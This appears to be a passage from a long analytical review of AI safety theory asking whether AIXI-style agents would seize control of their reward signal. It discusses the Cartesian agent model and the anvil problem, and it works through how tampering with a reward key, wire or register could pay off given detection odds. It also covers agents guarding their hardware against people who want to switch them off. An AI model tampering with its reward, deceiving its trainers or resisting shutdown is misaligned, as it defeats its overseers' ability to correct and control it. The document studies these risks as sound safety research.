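AIXI Labs gives four examples of what it doesn't know about convergence. It asks how to model agents that are part of the world they reason about (a subject with its own set of objections to AIXI), how limits on computation and model size affect the preference for simple hypotheses, how to turn Solomonoff's weights, which add up to less than 1, into proper probabilities, and whether some other predictor is better than Solomonoff's. These questions are all about reasoning and prediction, so they don't address the critic's and Turner's doubt that training would give a system the goal of maximising reward.

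The phrase "some version of AIXI" is also ambiguous. Cole Wyeth, who helped to start the lab, worked with Hutter on *AIXI with general utility functions*, which covers agents with goals other than reward. If those agents count as versions of AIXI, a trained system could converge on one of them and have no interest in its reward channel. If only the reward-maximiser counts, the lab's belief is a much stronger claim about training.

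For now, Wyeth takes what he calls a "modest stance", which treats AIXI as the simplest model in which the difficulties of aligning a superintelligence show up. This stance does not require trained systems to converge on AIXI. Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, so it leaves out traps, which are mistakes with permanent consequences. Hutter's pair of worlds, in which the first action decides every later reward, is a simple trap. The lab regards traps as central to its main question of how to teach an agent to act on people's behalf without the agent corrupting the teaching.

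Even if the sceptics' objections hold, AIXI is still useful for testing proposed safeguards. If a safeguard fails for AIXI, its supporters have to explain which difference between AIXI and their own system would make the safeguard work there. But this test gives no estimate of how likely a trained system is to seize its reward.

One of AIXI Labs' stated aims is to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence threatens human survival, though it promises to publish contrary findings. Genewein and colleagues also treat AIXI as the limit of machine intelligence, but they include Wyeth and Hutter, so their agreement adds little independent support. They concede that AIXI theory is arguably not the main driver of modern AI, and that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in ours.

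### Evidence that would separate the two sides

The critic of AIXI Labs has proposed a theoretical test that would require the lab to describe a series of agents that solve harder and harder assistance games, until one suddenly stops responding to what people mean. To be convincing, the series should start with short tasks and predictable behaviour, as real development has, and extend the horizon gradually. Such a series would show that a system can pass every earlier check and still end up like AIXI.

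Turner's definition of a reward optimiser suggests an experiment in which researchers could offer a trained agent a choice between doing the task without the reward and getting the reward without doing the task. They could then repeat this with agents that have longer horizons and broader training. If trained agents converge on AIXI's reward-maximising behaviour, these agents should choose the reward more often. If Turner is right, the choice should depend on what training happened to strengthen, and greater capability alone should not change it.

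An experiment to test whether agents seize their reward has to give them the option of seizing the reward signal itself. An agent that copies the expected answers into a program to pass its tests has cheated, but a system that does not pursue the signal might do the same because training reinforced passing tests. Experiments on working agents can confuse this kind of cheating with pursuit of the signal.

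It also matters which systems researchers test. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so comparing it with a finished model is misleading. A fair comparison would set AIXI against a whole training method, or the finished model against an AIXI that has received the same data. AIXI Labs' claim is about agents that keep learning over long horizons, and Genewein and colleagues list continual learning and robust planning among the weaknesses of today's models. A model that ignored the reward after it had stopped learning would therefore be weak evidence against the claim.

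An agent like AIXI could also choose the task for fear of losing later rewards, so researchers would need to include cases in which the agent has good reason to believe that taking the reward is safe. If capable agents with long horizons still chose the task in those cases, that would be strong evidence for Turner's view.

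## Where the boundary between agent and world falls

Anyone designing an experiment in which an agent can seize its reward signal has to decide what the signal is. It could be the trainer's opinion, the key the trainer presses, the wire from the keyboard, or a number in the computer's memory. Hutter's definition of AIXI leaves this open because it counts the whole path from the trainer's opinion to the computer's memory as part of the environment.

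### What the Cartesian model fixes

AIXI is a Cartesian agent, meaning that it stands outside the world it acts on. The term comes from René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. Wyeth and Hutter explain this separation using the agent's policy, the rule that turns each possible history into an action. A percept can change AIXI's next action, because the policy depends on the history, but nothing in the environment can overwrite the policy itself. In the model, AIXI also always remembers every past cycle correctly and keeps calculating in every future one.

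The model does not specify which physical things its symbols stand for. The action "left" might be a number in a register (a tiny memory cell in the processor), a current in a motor, or the movement of an arm. The model also does not restrict how the environment produces the reward, so AIXI can influence the reward by any means the world allows.

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. Alexei can treat the game as a function, working out which picture each button would produce and pressing the one with the best result. Emmy's choice is a fact about her world. If she knows herself well enough to be certain she will take a ten-dollar bill, the probability that she takes a five-dollar bill is zero, and calculating what would follow if she did means dividing zero by zero. AIXI never has this problem, because each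 program in its mixture accepts any sequence of actions as input, including sequences AIXI would never choose.

Like Emmy, any robot that engineers build will be smaller than its environment, have parts that can break, and have no clear line where its inputs begin.

### One reward from judgement to input

Suppose a trainer watches a robot clean a floor and types a reward of 0.7. A wire carries the signal to the robot's computer, where a program converts it into a number and stores it in a register. The agent's algorithm then reads the register. A diagram of this system could place the boundary between agent and world after any of these steps.

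| Last link outside the agent | Tampering that this link adds to the model | What the model still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer's judgement | Deceiving or threatening the trainer | Tampering with the key and everything after it |
| The key | Putting a brick on the key | Tampering with the wire, program and register |
| The wire | Splicing in a false signal | Tampering with the program and register |
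| The conversion program | Rewriting the program | Tampering with the register |
| The register | Overwriting the stored number | Damage to the processor that reads it |

Researchers have described tampering at most of these links. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an agent that plays a board game and interferes with the sensor that counts the score. It also warns that an agent with a human in its reward loop has a reason to coerce or harm that person. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives software updates wirelessly from its manufacturer and designs its own update, which replaces its reward program with one that always gives the maximum. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) covers systems in which a program learns from people's feedback how to score the agent. The agent might interfere with the feedback, the observations that the program scores,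 the program's code, or the register that holds the result.

Moving the line in the diagram changes only which kinds of tampering the designers' analysis can reveal, and all of them remain possible. If the designers draw the boundary after the key, the reward in their model always equals the number the trainer typed, but the real algorithm still reads the register. If a spliced wire puts a 1 there after the trainer has typed 0.7, the designers' model fails, as the distal hypothesis did in Cohen's test with the paper. Hibbard's proposal to compute the reward inside the agent shortens the exposed path, but the agent still depends on sensors outside it.

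*REALab* (2020), a paper on tampering, calls feedback "embedded" if the agent can influence the mechanism that provides it. The feedback the agent observes then depends on the state of the environment as well as on the feedback that someone gave. AIXI's mixture includes every computable way this could happen. It includes no program in which the environment damages AIXI's own reasoning, which is the gap in the table's last row.

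### The anvil problem

Yudkowsky had listed AIXI's reward channel and its inability to foresee the effect of a blow to its head as separate faults. In *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, the writer Rob Bensinger traces both to the Cartesian boundary. In his story, engineers run AIXI on a sufficiently powerful computer and reward it for doing science well. Once it outperforms every human scientist, they let it design its own experiments, and it drops an anvil on its head to see what happens. AIXI chooses this action by comparing the percepts its programs predict will follow the impact, but no program can predict that AIXI will stop calculating.

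Bensinger also goes too far in claiming that AIXI's hypotheses include no sequences of percepts that end, because some programs in Hutter's mixture stop printing. A program that stops printing when the anvil lands adds nothing to the value of dropping it, just like a program that predicts a reward of zero in every cycle.

A better objection is that such programs have little weight. A program needs extra instructions to stop printing when the anvil lands, and nothing in AIXI's experience so far is evidence for them. If the instructions take 20 bits, the program has about a millionth of the weight of one that keeps printing. One reader replied that after long training, the shortest programs that still fit AIXI's experience should be those that describe the physical world accurately, so AIXI could learn about anvils as people do. This is plausible for some kinds of damage. If the anvil crushes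 the camera and the reward wire, an accurate simulation of the room predicts a black picture and no reward without any special instruction. But if it crushes only the processor, the same simulation shows the camera and wire still working, so AIXI expects to keep collecting reward.

An agent like this would guard its reward wire and neglect its processor. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 per cycle, 1,000 cycles remain, and there is an even chance that someone is about to cut the wire. Fitting a steel cover takes ten cycles without reward but raises the expected total from 500 to 990, so the agent fits one. If the threat is to the processor instead, the agent expects 1,000 without a cover and 990 with one, so it leaves the processor exposed.

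*The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger's sequel, is a dialogue in which Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, first suggests attaching a scanner that shows AIXI the state of its own transistors. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings but would still assume that its future actions will follow from correct memories. Xia also suggests lowering the reward whenever AIXI approaches a cliff. AIXI would then learn which dangers its trainers notice, which may not include unfamiliar ones. It might also notice that the punishments come only when a hand is near the button, and test this by going to the edge when nobody is there. This is the same kind of test as Cohen's piece of paper, so the curiosity that leads an agent to its reward channel also undermines the training meant to keep it alive.

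Another commenter on *Solomonoff Cartesianism* objected that the anvil is a problem for any agent that learns by trial and error in a world with irreversible mistakes, whether or not it can model itself. Bensinger replied that no living person has experienced death, yet people foresee it because they see others die and consider themselves similar. AIXI can watch another machine break, but it has no hypothesis in which it is that kind of machine. This difference may not explain why people survive, though. A reader of the sequel remarked that their children would have been maimed or killed long ago by mistakes like AIXI's without their parents watching them.

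### Christiano's argument that actions would seem to have no effect

Bensinger's AIXI overestimates its independence from its hardware. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a physical approximation of AIXI would probably reach the opposite conclusion, that its choices affect nothing. He puts the agent in an indestructible box to set the anvil aside. One wire brings inputs into the box and another carries outputs away. The universe outside follows simple laws, which the agent has worked out, and two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

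- Under the control hypothesis, the agent's outputs determine the signal on the output wire, and everything else follows physical law.
- Under the spectator hypothesis, the agent's outputs do nothing, and everything follows physical law, including the machine in the box.

Because the machine computes the outputs, physical law alone puts the right signal on the wire, so the spectator and control hypotheses make the same predictions. But the control hypothesis also has to specify how the outputs take over the wire. Christiano estimates that this takes 10,000 bits, which he considers optimistic, so the universal prior gives the spectator hypothesis about 2<sup>10,000</sup> times as much weight.

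The hypothesis that the agent is only a spectator has no influence on its choice, because every action then earns the same reward. The choice depends on the programs in which actions do matter, and many of these are far shorter than the control hypothesis. In Christiano's example, the outputs do nothing unless the agent sends a particular string of 19 digits, which brings a large reward. If this exception takes 100 bits to describe, the program outweighs the control hypothesis by a factor of 2<sup>9,900</sup>. The agent would send the string, receive nothing unusual, and move on to another string. It would do no useful work and would seize its reward only by luck.

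Christiano considers one way an approximation of AIXI might avoid favouring the spectator hypothesis. It can't simulate the universe that contains it, so it can check only a few of the hypothesis's predictions. If it treats each unchecked bit as a coin toss, each one halves the hypothesis's weight, and 10,000 of them cancel the hypothesis's advantage. He doubts that a competent reasoner would do this, since it should give some fixed probability to the hypothesis being exactly right. An agent that could watch its own circuits would also see the physical causes of its outputs.

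### Wyeth's replies

In a comment on Christiano's post, Wyeth replies that AIXI's complexity penalty applies to predicting percepts but not actions, because each program receives the actions as input. A program that must predict a picture of the robot's arm can read "left" from its input, while a program that ignores the input has to compute that the agent will choose "left". Wyeth concludes that Christiano's argument mainly applies to agents whose actions can be corrupted, or to a different kind of agent that predicts its actions and percepts together.

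This does not fully answer Christiano, whose control hypothesis already receives the actions as input and uses the 10,000 bits to describe where they enter the world. A stronger defence of AIXI is that a spectator program would have to compute AIXI's choices, and no program can do this for every history because AIXI is uncomputable. But that defence does not cover the computable approximations that Christiano discusses.

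Wyeth's other reply is that the spectator hypothesis should cancel out, since it adds the same amount to the value of every action. This is correct, but it doesn't cancel the programs with secret strings. Another commenter suggested that these cancel too, because a program that rewards a string has a counterpart of about the same length that penalises it. Christiano considers exact cancellation wildly unlikely. With his figures, even a remainder of one part in a billion would easily outweigh the control hypothesis, so the outcome depends on whether describing the agent's control takes as many bits as he supposes.

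Wyeth also argues that engineers can teach a modified AIXI to avoid the anvil. AIXI can handle some interference with its actions without modification. An AIXI specialist who commented anonymously on Bensinger's first post gave the example of a world in which, after cycle 718, choosing one action has the effect of another. AIXI can learn this world because it is computable. Interference inside the processor is harder to handle, because it changes the action before the history records it. Under the usual definition, AIXI treats the altered action as if someone else had chosen it, and learns nothing about its processor.

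The modified agent disregards the recorded actions. In each cycle it recalculates from its past percepts what it would have chosen in every earlier cycle, and treats those choices as its actions. Suppose engineers hold a magnet near its processor in ten trials, and each time the recalculated choice is "left" but the camera shows the arm going right. Without the magnet, the arm moves as chosen. The shortest programs that fit the history will then include a rule that physical interference with the processor overrides the agent's choices. Combined with ordinary physics, this rule suggests that an anvil would override them permanently, perhaps with no reward ever again. The agent can therefore avoid the anvil without hypothesising that its reasoning takes place in the processor.

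In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia proposes a similar lesson, using a magnet that slows the robot's right arm. Bensinger objects that an agent learns little from tampering that makes it forget the tampering. The same objection applies to Wyeth's agent, which relies on an accurate memory of its percepts. The agent also needs engineers who can demonstrate the danger without destroying the machine.

### The boundary's effect on each step

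The influence step does not depend on the Cartesian assumption. A robot's wire is equally exposed whether or not the theory describes the robot as part of the world. The knowledge step requires only hypotheses about keys, wires and registers. AIXI has these, so it can learn how to control its reward without understanding what it is itself. Christiano's argument would invalidate the knowledge step, but an agent that tries secret strings all day would also fail at its work, so developers would probably discard it.

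The assumption strengthens the preference step because it can remove a deterrent. Suppose that honest work would bring a total reward of 60 over the next 100 cycles and covering the camera with paper would bring 100, but there is an even chance that the operators would respond by immediately smashing the processor. An agent that knows this would end its rewards expects 50 from cheating and keeps working. An agent that expects its percepts to continue after the processor is smashed expects 100 and cheats. A threat to cut off its reward would still deter the second agent, since it can represent a reward of zero.

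The Cartesian assumption weakens the defence step. Bensinger also predicts that AIXI would seize its reward button by force, but he doubts that Cartesian agents could improve themselves enough to plausibly become a dangerous superintelligence. An agent that fights for its button but ignores a person with a hammer beside its processor is easier to stop than the one Yudkowsky predicts. People could not rely on this weakness for long. The processor and the reward register usually share a case, so an agent that guards the register also protects the processor. Wyeth's training would also remove the weakness, since an agent that has learned to keep anvils away from its processor has the same reason to keep away people who want to switch it off.

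## Which explanation of its reward a simplicity prior favours

An agent has a reason to guard its reward register only if some of its hypotheses connect the reward to the register. AIXI has both these proximal hypotheses and distal ones, and accurately reported rewards cannot change their relative weight. That weight depends on the lengths of the programs that encode them, and so does AIXI's decision about whether to test them by holding a piece of paper in front of Cohen's camera.

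### What each program contains

AIXI's programs have to output camera images as well as rewards. To do this accurately for the room with the box, both the proximal and the distal program need a model of the room, including the light, the people and the box. They also need to model whatever makes the box display 0.6 rather than 0.3, because those digits appear in the images. The box measures how good the world is, so this could require simulating the entire planet.

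| Part of the program | Proximal (register) | Distal (display) |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the world, including the box | Needed | The same |
| Where in that model the pictures come from | Needed | The same |
| Where the reward comes from | A register in the computer | The display on the box |
| How to turn this into a number | Read the stored number | Convert the lit digits into a number |

Suppose the shared parts take w bits, and the last two rows take another p bits in the proximal program and d bits in the distal one. The ratio of their weights is

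$$\frac{2^{-(w+p)}}{2^{-(w+d)}}=2^{\,d-p}$$

The length of the world model cancels out. If d is 200 and p is 190, the proximal program has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times the weight of the distal one, whether w is a million or a billion.

Both programs have to model the box, which does the evaluating, so the distal program doesn't have to state the designers' values from scratch. If it did, it would be hopelessly long, because nobody can write down in full what makes a world good. Similarly, when a trainer gives the reward at a keyboard, any program that predicts which key the trainer will press has to model how the trainer judges the robot's work, including lapses of attention. The distal program also has to separate the trainer's wishes from those lapses.

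Theorists who study how to infer preferences from behaviour disagree about how much complexity is added by separating a person's wishes from their lapses. Some think it adds little, because wishes combined with lapses may be the simplest way to generate the behaviour. Others reply that an account of the lapses is extra information, and that an inverted account, in which the person wants the opposite and always gets it wrong, fits the behaviour equally well and is about as short.

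### Arguments for each ranking

The best argument that the proximal program is shorter starts from the second row of the table. Every program must locate where camera data enters the computer in order to print the pictures. The reward enters the same computer, so a few more bits should be enough to find it. A program that reads the reward from the display must instead locate a separate object elsewhere in the room and convert its digits into a number.

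AIXI also adds the weights of all programs that make the same prediction. Programs that tie the reward to the camera's view, the wire, the digit-reading software or the register all predict that the paper will work. Four such programs of equal length would together have the weight of one program that is 2 bits shorter.

The argument for the distal program is that a model of the world need not include circuits. A model that describes the room in terms of people and furniture already includes the box, so defining reward as "the number on the box" adds little to the program's length. Defining it as the value in a register adds much more if the model has no computer in it. Chess is the extreme case, as Cohen concedes, because a model of the game contains only a board and pieces.

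This argument is probably weaker for AIXI than for an agent with limited memory. AIXI's programs have to reproduce every picture exactly, so any detail that a program's model cannot explain has to be written into the program bit by bit. Suppose modelling the camera's electronics saves just one bit per picture. After 10,000 pictures, a program that models them can be 10,000 bits longer elsewhere and still have the same total length as one that doesn't. A long history therefore favours detailed models that already contain the computer.

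Cohen also defends the assumption that an advanced agent will have no large bias towards the distal hypothesis. He regards dismissing a hypothesis that people would find reasonable as dogmatic, and expects a dogmatic agent to perform badly in general. But a bias confined to the source of the reward would not hurt the agent's performance while the camera's view stayed clear, so it might not show in the agent's ordinary behaviour. Cohen himself, using deliberately optimistic figures, gave a 25 per cent chance that at least 35 per cent of very advanced agents built without precautions would have such a bias.

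That figure is a judgement, because nobody has measured the length of either program. Nobody could measure them exactly, since no general method finds the shortest program that produces a given output. Nobody has written even a long program that predicts a real room. Christiano guessed that describing where an agent's outputs enter the world would take 10,000 bits. If locating the display and the register each took about that many bits, a 1 per cent error in either estimate would be 100 bits.

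### How many bits decide the test

Suppose the agent earns 0.8 per step by honest work and has 10,000 steps left. If the proximal hypothesis is true, a paper marked "1" raises its reward by 0.2 per step, a gain G of 2,000 in total. If the distal hypothesis is true, the test fails and costs the agent C, which is 1 if the test only wastes a step. The agent should test when the odds in favour of the proximal hypothesis are greater than C/G. Since those odds are 2<sup>d−p</sup>, the condition in bits is

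$$d-p\;>\;\log_2\frac{C}{G}$$

With C = 1 and G = 2,000, the right side is about −11, so the agent tests unless the distal program is at least about 11 bits shorter. Eleven bits is less than two characters of ordinary computer text, and is enough to pick one object out of 2,048. The distal program would have this advantage if the register took about 11 more bits to specify than the display.

If the operators respond to a failed test by ending all reward, the agent loses the 8,000 it would have earned honestly. C/G is then 4, and the agent tests only if the proximal program is at least 2 bits shorter.

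| Cost of a failed test | Odds needed for the proximal hypothesis | The agent tests if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2,000 | The distal program is less than 11 bits shorter |
| 100 | 1 to 20 | The distal program is less than 4.3 bits shorter |
| 2,000 | 1 to 1 | The proximal program is shorter |
| 8,000 | 4 to 1 | The proximal program is more than 2 bits shorter |

Cohen and his co-authors assume separately that the agent has no large bias towards the distal hypothesis and that it loses little by testing, but each assumption can make up for the other. The argument still holds under a moderate bias towards the distal hypothesis if the agent would lose little reward by testing, but it needs a bias towards the proximal hypothesis if a failed test would lose the agent all its future reward.

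The horizon matters only when a failed test would lose little reward. With 10 million steps left, the gain from a successful test is 2 million, so the distal program has to be about 21 bits shorter to prevent the test. Each doubling of the horizon adds one bit. If a failed test would lose all future reward, a longer horizon increases the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so the threshold stays at 2 bits.

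The severe case is unrealistic in one respect, because operators who see the paper will probably switch the agent off without checking which hypothesis is true. Let c be the chance that they notice and end all reward, whichever hypothesis is true. Ignoring the wasted step, the agent tests only if its probability for the proximal hypothesis exceeds 4c/(1 − c). If c is 0.1 per cent, this threshold is about 0.4 per cent, so the distal program can be nearly 8 bits shorter than the proximal one without preventing the test. If c is 1 per cent, it can be between 4 and 5 bits shorter. Once c exceeds 20 per cent, even an agent certain of the proximal hypothesis will not test. With these figures, better surveillance would protect the designers more reliably than relying on any plausible guess about program lengths.

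### The choice of machine

A program's length depends on its programming language. For AIXI, that language is set by a universal Turing machine called the reference machine, but AIXI's definition does not specify which one to use. An invariance theorem shows that changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, because any universal machine can run another's programs if it first receives a translator.

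This is good enough for prediction, because the length of the shortest program limits the errors that Solomonoff's method makes. A poorly chosen machine therefore adds a limited number of errors, and the data eventually outweigh the choice of machine. Honest rewards never distinguish the proximal hypothesis from the distal one, so there the constant can matter for as long as the camera's view stays clear. A translator could easily take thousands of bits, whereas the largest threshold above is about 21 bits.

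For example, suppose two AIXI agents use different universal machines. Machine A has a short instruction for reading a memory cell, so the register rule takes 10 bits and the display rule takes 30. Machine B has a short instruction for looking up an object in a scene, so the register rule takes 30 bits and the display rule takes 10. On A, the proximal program has about a million times the weight of the distal one, and the agent tests even if failure would mean losing its whole future. On B, the proximal program has about a millionth the weight of the distal one, and the agent won't test even if the test takes only one step.

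Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this problem is general. They showed that AIXI can have no invariance theorem like the one for prediction, and that a bad choice of machine can make it misbehave drastically. They call AIXI "a relative theory" for this reason.

Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which the agent has no preference between actions. Suppose the agent has two possible actions and a lifetime of m cycles. Every program on the machine must begin with a key of m bits. Whenever the key has a 1 in the position for the current cycle, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program. All keys have the same length, so for every program that rewards holding up the paper, there is one with equal prior weight that rewards leaving it alone. The agent therefore expects the same total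 reward from every action, and whether it tampers depends on how it breaks ties. They also describe a machine on which AIXI sticks to whatever behaviour someone has chosen for it in advance, which is relevant to whether it would explore at all.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the first of these machines is unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime. Accepting only natural machines might rule out such cases, but theorists have not agreed on what makes a machine natural, and they see no answer in sight. Even a definition that excluded the machine with the key would help little here, because it would have to fix the relative lengths of two short rules to within about a dozen bits. Ordinary programming languages differ by more than that, and none of them is especially unnatural.

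### Building in the bias

If the ranking depends on the machine, designers can in principle always choose a machine that favours the distal hypothesis. Leike and Hutter prove that scaling down a universal prior and giving the freed weight to any one computable environment produces another universal prior. A designer could keep 1 per cent for the ordinary prior and give 99 per cent to a program for the room in which the reward comes from the display. AIXI would then begin almost certain of the distal hypothesis and would not spend even one step testing it.

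That program is hard to write. The extra weight belongs to one particular environment, and it is lost if that environment's predictions about the furniture are badly wrong. The designers could instead spread the weight over every program in which the reward comes from the display, but they would need a way to recognise such programs. Nothing in a program's code marks one variable as the display and another as the register. Hibbard's agent had the same problem finding John Smith's health in a model that nobody had written.

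Sometimes a designer can favour one family of hypotheses without inspecting each program. *Agents and Devices* (2018) compares two explanations of a system's behaviour, that it is an agent pursuing a goal or that it is a device that just turns inputs into outputs. In one version, devices are penalised for computing time but agents are not penalised for planning, so almost everything may look like an agent. The suggested correction is to count the length of an agent's goal twice, which gives a 20-bit goal the weight of a 40-bit one. A designer could penalise the proximal family in the same way, but the comparison defines its two families separately from the start, whereas AIXI draws its programs from a single unlabelled pool.

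Cohen and colleagues wanted BoMAI, their agent in a sealed room, to dismiss programs in which its reward depends on how its actions affect the world outside. Their prior penalises a program for the memory it uses during an episode. They argue that an accurate model of the room and the outside world takes more memory than an accurate model of the room alone, so a large enough penalty should eliminate the dangerous programs. Memory used between episodes, when the door may be open, is not penalised. The proof that BoMAI is probably unambitious in the limit relies on this assumption about memory, and so does the later version by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). The memory requirements, like the program lengths, have been argued for but not measured.

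The memory penalty works for BoMAI because the dangerous programs have to model more of the world than the safe ones. In the example of the box and the camera, the proximal and distal programs model the same world, and if either has to keep track of more, it is probably the distal one. The penalty would not help there and might make matters worse by favouring the proximal program.

In the lesson proposed on Hear This Idea, operators cover the camera and press a button to cancel the reward. This was meant to lengthen the proximal program but not the distal one. Cohen's analysis assumes that the agent sees no reward while the button is down, so any prediction for those cycles fits. But AIXI receives a reward in every cycle. If the computer records 0 during the lesson while the box shows 0.6, the distal program needs an exception too. The operators could avoid this by typing in 0.6 themselves.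 The program that reads the camera's view would then need an exception and the distal program would not. But the typed number passes through the register, so the program that reads the register would not need an exception either. The lesson would leave that program, the most dangerous hypothesis, as short as before.

Suppose designers somehow gave every display program an advantage of 1,000 bits. An accident could still refute the plain display program, for example if a visitor's badge marked "1" blocked the camera. But a version with an exception for that moment might be only 40 bits longer, and it would still be far ahead of the register program. At that rate, the advantage would last for 25 accidents. However, the agent also considers a general exception, in which the reward is the number on whatever blocks the view. If that took 100 bits, it would be shorter than three separate exceptions.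 After the third accident, the agent would therefore expect a paper marked "1" to bring it a reward of 1, even though it still favoured the display over the register by hundreds of bits.

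## Whether the agent would discover that it can control its reward

Holding up the sheet of paper is an experiment, and AIXI runs an experiment only if it expects to gain reward from it. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. If it stops before it has interfered with its reward channel, it may never learn that it can control the channel. The argument that AIXI would seize its reward requires it to learn this, so the argument fails if it doesn't.

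### When a Bayesian agent stops trying

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes a small example of an agent that gives up. The agent has two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of one half that the step never comes and one quarter that action 1 gives 1 from the beginning, and spreads the rest over later steps. Each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so rewards more than a few dozen steps away barely affect the agent's choices.

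At the start, a failed try of action 1 gives the agent nothing for one step and 0.5 afterwards, which is worth 0.45 on a scale where a constant 0.5 is worth 0.5. Trying the action is therefore worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is more than 0.5, so the agent should try it. But suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. The chance that the action will ever give reward is now 1 in 103, and another try is worth at most 0.455. Since this is less than 0.5, the agent never tries again, even if action 1 would start to give reward at step 200.

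Action 1 could be trying the door of a cabinet that holds the reward wiring and that someone may one day leave unlocked. An agent that finds the door locked at step 100 stops checking. A more patient agent checks for longer but also gives up eventually. If each step's reward counts for 0.999 times as much as the one before, finding the door locked at step 1,000 is enough to make the agent stop.

Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI is sometimes suboptimal for a reason of this kind. He extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to any static prior, meaning one fixed by the designers at the start. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI's average shortfall from the best possible reward would shrink to zero in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, explain that Orseau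 refuted this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this somewhat surprising because Bayesian agents are normally assumed to balance exploring against earning reward in a principled way. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't have this problem because the data it receives don't depend on what it does.

*Editors' Introduction* (Hutter, Stephan and colleagues, 2010), the preface to the conference volume containing Orseau's paper, describes his theorem as proof that there are environments AIXI cannot learn, and concludes that the standard of optimality was too strong. The theorem does not show that a room with a badly guarded reward cable is one of those environments.

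### Fear of endless zero reward

An agent can also fail to try to control its reward at all. Leike and Hutter constructed a machine on which AIXI sticks to a behaviour chosen in advance because it believes that any departure would probably end its reward. They start with any policy that a program could follow, then add a "hell" program. This program behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward for ever after the first departure. Hell gets a weight of 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number, and the ordinary mixture gets the rest. The result is still a universal prior, which Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior.

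If ε is 0.01, hell has 99 per cent of the weight. Even if every other program gave the maximum reward for a departure, the agent would expect less than 0.01 per step from departing, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from obeying. Obedience never lowers the weight of hell, because hell and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions about an obedient agent. If the task is to predict bits and the chosen policy gets every third bit right, AIXI does too, which is worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter's exception is an agent with a horizon of one step, which is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it".

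A fear about tampering alone is easier to work out. Suppose the agent now earns 0.5 per step. It expects tampering to bring 1 in every later step, unless a feared hypothesis is true, in which case tampering brings 0 for ever. If the feared hypothesis has weight w, tampering is worth 1 − w per step. The agent refrains when 1 − w is below 0.5, that is, when w is above 0.5. In general, an agent that earns h per step by honest work refrains when

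$$w\;>\;1-h$$

| Honest reward per step (h) | The agent refrains if the feared hypothesis has a weight above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 |

An agent that already receives high reward can be deterred from tampering by a small risk of losing it. Ring and Orseau's threshold on P(DB) concerns whether a means of tampering exists, while this agent knows that one exists and is uncertain only whether using it is worth the risk.

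But w may be far below 0.5. If operators really would cut off a tamperer's reward, an accurate model of the room already includes this. Hell adds a penalty that nothing in the room would cause, so it takes extra bits to describe on an ordinary machine. If it takes 20 extra bits, Hell has about a millionth of the weight of its rival and deters only an agent that already earns almost the maximum reward. The dogmatic prior works because, on its machine, the penalty takes almost no extra bits to describe.

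Leike and Hutter consider excluding dogmatic machines by requiring short translators in both directions between any acceptable machine and a reference machine. With ε at 0.01, a program for the ordinary machine needs only 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. The translator in the other direction has to contain the policy, but it is also short if the policy is to do nothing. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the reference.

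A dogmatic prior could serve as a safeguard by making AIXI follow a policy that cleans the floor and leaves the reward cable alone. But AIXI would then do just what the policy does, so running the policy directly would be easier.

Readers of *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a LessWrong post about the dogmatic prior, discussed how to cure an agent with such a prior. One imagined an AIXI that endlessly prints "I am stupid". Its operators could give it no reward until its expected reward fell below ε, but if ε were tiny, an occasional stray reward caused by a cosmic ray might keep it printing. Another suggested a learning phase in which operators override the agent's controls. This would work well against Leike and Hutter's hell, since forcing the agent to deviate once and then giving it a normal reward would refute the hell completely. The first reader asked how the operators would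 know when they had overridden the agent enough. A prior might give a large weight to a world just like ours except that wonderful things happen if the sun blows up, and no training could safely correct that belief.

Fear of the reward cable is hard to train away for a different reason. Operators would have to make the agent tamper with the cable and then let it keep the reward, and they would not want to teach it that tampering brings reward.

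### What the agent can learn by watching

In Cohen, Catt and Hutter's example, the agent receives rewards and no observations, so it can learn what an action does only by taking it. A robot with a camera can also learn by watching. Suppose its trainer's sleeve catches the key for the highest reward, and the robot receives a 1 while the floor is still dirty. Like the visitor's badge in front of the camera, this accident is evidence against programs in which the reward follows the trainer's opinion. After a few such accidents, the shortest correction to those programs also predicts that the robot would get a 1 by pressing the key itself.

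The robot could therefore become confident that pressing the key produces reward without ever having pressed it. Watching an engineer rewire another robot, or reading its own service manual, might also teach it how to control its reward. This is the best reply to anyone who uses Orseau's result to dismiss the seizure claim. AIXI can stop experimenting and still learn from what it observes, and people handling keys and wires around it are likely to reveal how its reward is controlled.

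Watching does not help an agent with a dogmatic prior, because the hell program reproduces the same pictures, including the sleeve and the unearned reward, and differs only in what it predicts if the robot presses the key itself. Observation can teach an agent how the reward works, but it cannot remove the agent's fear of what will happen if it acts.

### Agents that try everything

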